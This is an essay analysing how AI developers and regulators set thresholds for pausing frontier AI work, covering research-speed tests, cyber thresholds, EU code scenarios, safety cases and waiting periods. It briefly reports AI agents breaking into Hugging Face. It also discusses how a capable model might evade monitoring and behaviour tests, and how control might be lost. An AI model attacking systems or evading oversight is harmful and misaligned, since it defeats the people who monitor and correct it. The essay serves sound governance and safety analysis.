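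### The twofold test

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of its research threshold then in force. But it admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case identifying the most immediate risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. The company could therefore set the threshold without specifying how a model might cause harm, but would have to describe the likeliest ways once a model crossed it.

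Anthropic had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6. This seems a sensible response to a test that had become hard to apply. Writing a report is a small burden compared with stopping development, so an unnecessary one does little harm.

In July, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Opus 5 that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and had not dramatically accelerated research. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company again rated the risk from automated AI research as low and described Mythos 5.1 as well below the ability of its own researchers. But a model can speed up research without replacing anyone, as METR found at Anthropic, so only the finding about acceleration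 directly addresses the twofold test.

METR's figures don't clearly show whether Anthropic has passed the threshold of 2. Its central estimate implies that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If AI's share of the added speed is the same across METR's range, the lower and upper figures for total acceleration correspond to about 1.2 and 2.1, so the threshold is near the top. METR also compared recent progress at Anthropic with the company's own earlier rate, while the policy uses progress in 2018–2024 as the baseline. Anyone applying the test has to choose a measure of AI's overall capabilities, estimate a baseline, work out what would have happened without AI and decide how long the acceleration must last, and each of these choices could change the answer.

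Version 3 of the policy added published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of all deployed models. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it. In November 2026 the company used that freedom to postpone training its next model until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* reproduces the company's explanation that the next generation of models needs a higher standard of security and alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no safety incident had prompted it. This was probably the company's most expensive safety decision of the autumn, and he justified it by the state of the safeguards rather than by a measured doubling.

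OpenAI's cyber threshold had a more visible effect. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune (2026) that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also suggested that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. People can therefore disagree about a threshold even when it describes an act, but here they could argue about what the agents had done, which is much easier than estimating how fast research would have gone without AI.

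On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of a certain type and was preparing a new version of its safety rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI might have acted even without a threshold, since the agents had just broken into another company, but the threshold gave outsiders a promise to hold the company to.

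### Scenarios under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to describe how their models could lead to harm. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

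The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each serious risk they identify, they must write scenarios of how it might come about, then use those scenarios to work out the pathways by which the model could cause the harm.

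The argument from P1 to P4 wouldn't satisfy these requirements, because "the model becomes superintelligent and something terrible happens" doesn't explain how the harm would come about. But a company still can't ignore the danger, because the code lists loss of control as a risk whether or not anyone has explained how it would happen. The company therefore has to work out the mechanism itself.

A company could already do much of that work. It could start from the July break-in and write out how the attack might have continued if the agents had had a more lasting goal. Staff could then ask which safeguard would stop each step and test whether that safeguard works. This would be useful even if no superintelligence ever took that route.

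But companies may prepare only for the scenarios they have written. The code lets them judge how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them, so a company could choose a few that its existing safeguards already handle. Kaplan and Garrick's line for "other" accidents would still be blank, and an official might mistake a tidy set of scenarios for a complete one.

### Who has to prove what

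When a danger has no known pathway, whether a project continues depends heavily on who has to provide the evidence. If people must prove that the project is dangerous to stop it, this kind of danger will never stop it, but if developers must prove that it is safe to continue, they could be stopped indefinitely because they can't rule out a harm that nobody can describe.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. In Britain, for example, the operator of an offshore oil platform must get one accepted before running the platform. OpenAI's rule for Critical self-improvement already works in a similar way, because the company must stop until it has specified adequate safeguards, even if nobody has shown what would go wrong.

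Altman and Brockman want to extend this to the whole industry. They propose that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of thresholds. They argue that without shared rules, a cautious company loses ground to its rivals, as they say OpenAI did when it paused training in September. The proposal follows a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), he called on developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much their monitoring must improve before each threshold.

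OpenAI favours perplexity as the main measure. Perplexity is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a better model has a lower score. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The score doesn't measure harm or speed. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's scores, which come from its internal code. A company could therefore stay below a threshold on paper while its systems became much more capable at AI research.

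For the first threshold, OpenAI would ask whether developers can monitor what the model does. This is a clever choice when the route to harm is unknown, because developers can monitor a model without knowing what harm it might attempt. The *Preparedness Framework* lists other claims about a misaligned model that developers can also test without predicting its plan, for instance that it can't act on its own or has no access to any channel through which it could do harm.

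These claims get harder to defend as models improve. Developers will connect a useful research agent to computers and tools, so they will no longer be able to argue that it lacks the means to act. They will then have to rely more on monitoring and on tests of its behaviour, which a capable model may learn to evade. A safety case can also contain mistakes, as Ord and colleagues showed for other calculations of risk. Its writers also have a strong interest in concluding that development can continue. An outside reviewer could catch some of these mistakes.

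In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully people train and examine their models. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, his proposals include compulsory risk assessments for internal use as well as release, and independent auditors with the legal power to block an unacceptably dangerous model. He would also let regulators stop companies from training models above certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. He had already suggested such checkpoints in September, when NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* described them as requiring evidence of specific safety properties.

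In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that competent work and moderate caution can make the danger acceptably small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The disagreement affects what evidence a reviewer should accept in a safety case. If competent engineering is sufficient, a company can pass by showing that its monitoring and security work, but that evidence would not show that a superintelligence is safe if nobody yet knows how to align one.

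OpenAI hasn't settled who would enforce its November proposal, and a requirement to demonstrate safety means little unless someone can reject the demonstration. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said that its international standards were not meant to become a system for licensing or approving models, and that each government would decide whether to adopt them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

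### Speed as a trigger

A great advantage of a threshold based on speed is that people can use it without knowing how harm would occur, because they know how long their own work takes. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes 20 weeks to develop and testers need 13 weeks to examine it, so they finish before the next one arrives. If development time falls to four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, three more generations arrive before the testers have finished with the first. The company then knows that its oversight has fallen behind, whatever the models can do. This is also the main reason GovAI wants companies to report how fast their research is going.

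But AI progress can also speed up harmlessly. AI might find a series of ways to make existing abilities cheaper, or improve quickly at proving theorems while remaining poor at everything a takeover requires. A rule that stopped development in such cases would deprive people of the benefits and add little safety.

AI can also cause harm without any acceleration in its progress. Self-improvement played no part in the agents' attack on Hugging Face, as OpenAI acknowledged when it cited the incident as a warning in September. A novice could use a model to make a weapon even if AI progress had stopped. Gradual disempowerment requires only that machines be cheaper than workers. Speed thresholds therefore can't replace thresholds for particular harms, and all three companies have both.

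A company also has to decide how long an acceleration must last before it counts. If it reacts to one fast month, it will often stop for a random fluctuation, but progress continues while it waits. The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that OpenAI's rule would let about three years of progress accumulate, since the pace would be five times normal for seven months. Seven months at Anthropic's twofold pace would produce 14 months of progress. The criticism is fair if OpenAI relies on measured speed. The company's other sign, a superhuman research agent, could appear earlier, but OpenAI would have to recognise it.

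The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement or say what "several months" means, and that no outsider evaluated self-improvement for the GPT-5.5 system card. It proposes that companies stop when an independent body finds that AI can complete tasks that take a person two months, with a 50% success rate. This rule is clearer and relies on an outside judge, but it isn't measurable yet. METR, which developed the measure, warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

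Amodei's proposed speed limit avoids most of these measurements, and nobody has to calculate how much AI speeds up the research. The law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a new model develop its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic has begun testing a shorter version, in which staff may not use a new model to research the next one's capabilities for 14 days after training it. A 90-day wait would limit fully automated self-improvement to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to 26.

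The wait also gives people a fixed period to examine each model before it influences the next. But it limits only the number of generations, so each model could still be much more capable than the last. Companies would also need to agree on what counts as a new model, since they could otherwise avoid the wait by making many small updates to an old one. And because the rule covers only successors, it would not stop a model from causing harm in other ways during the 90 days.
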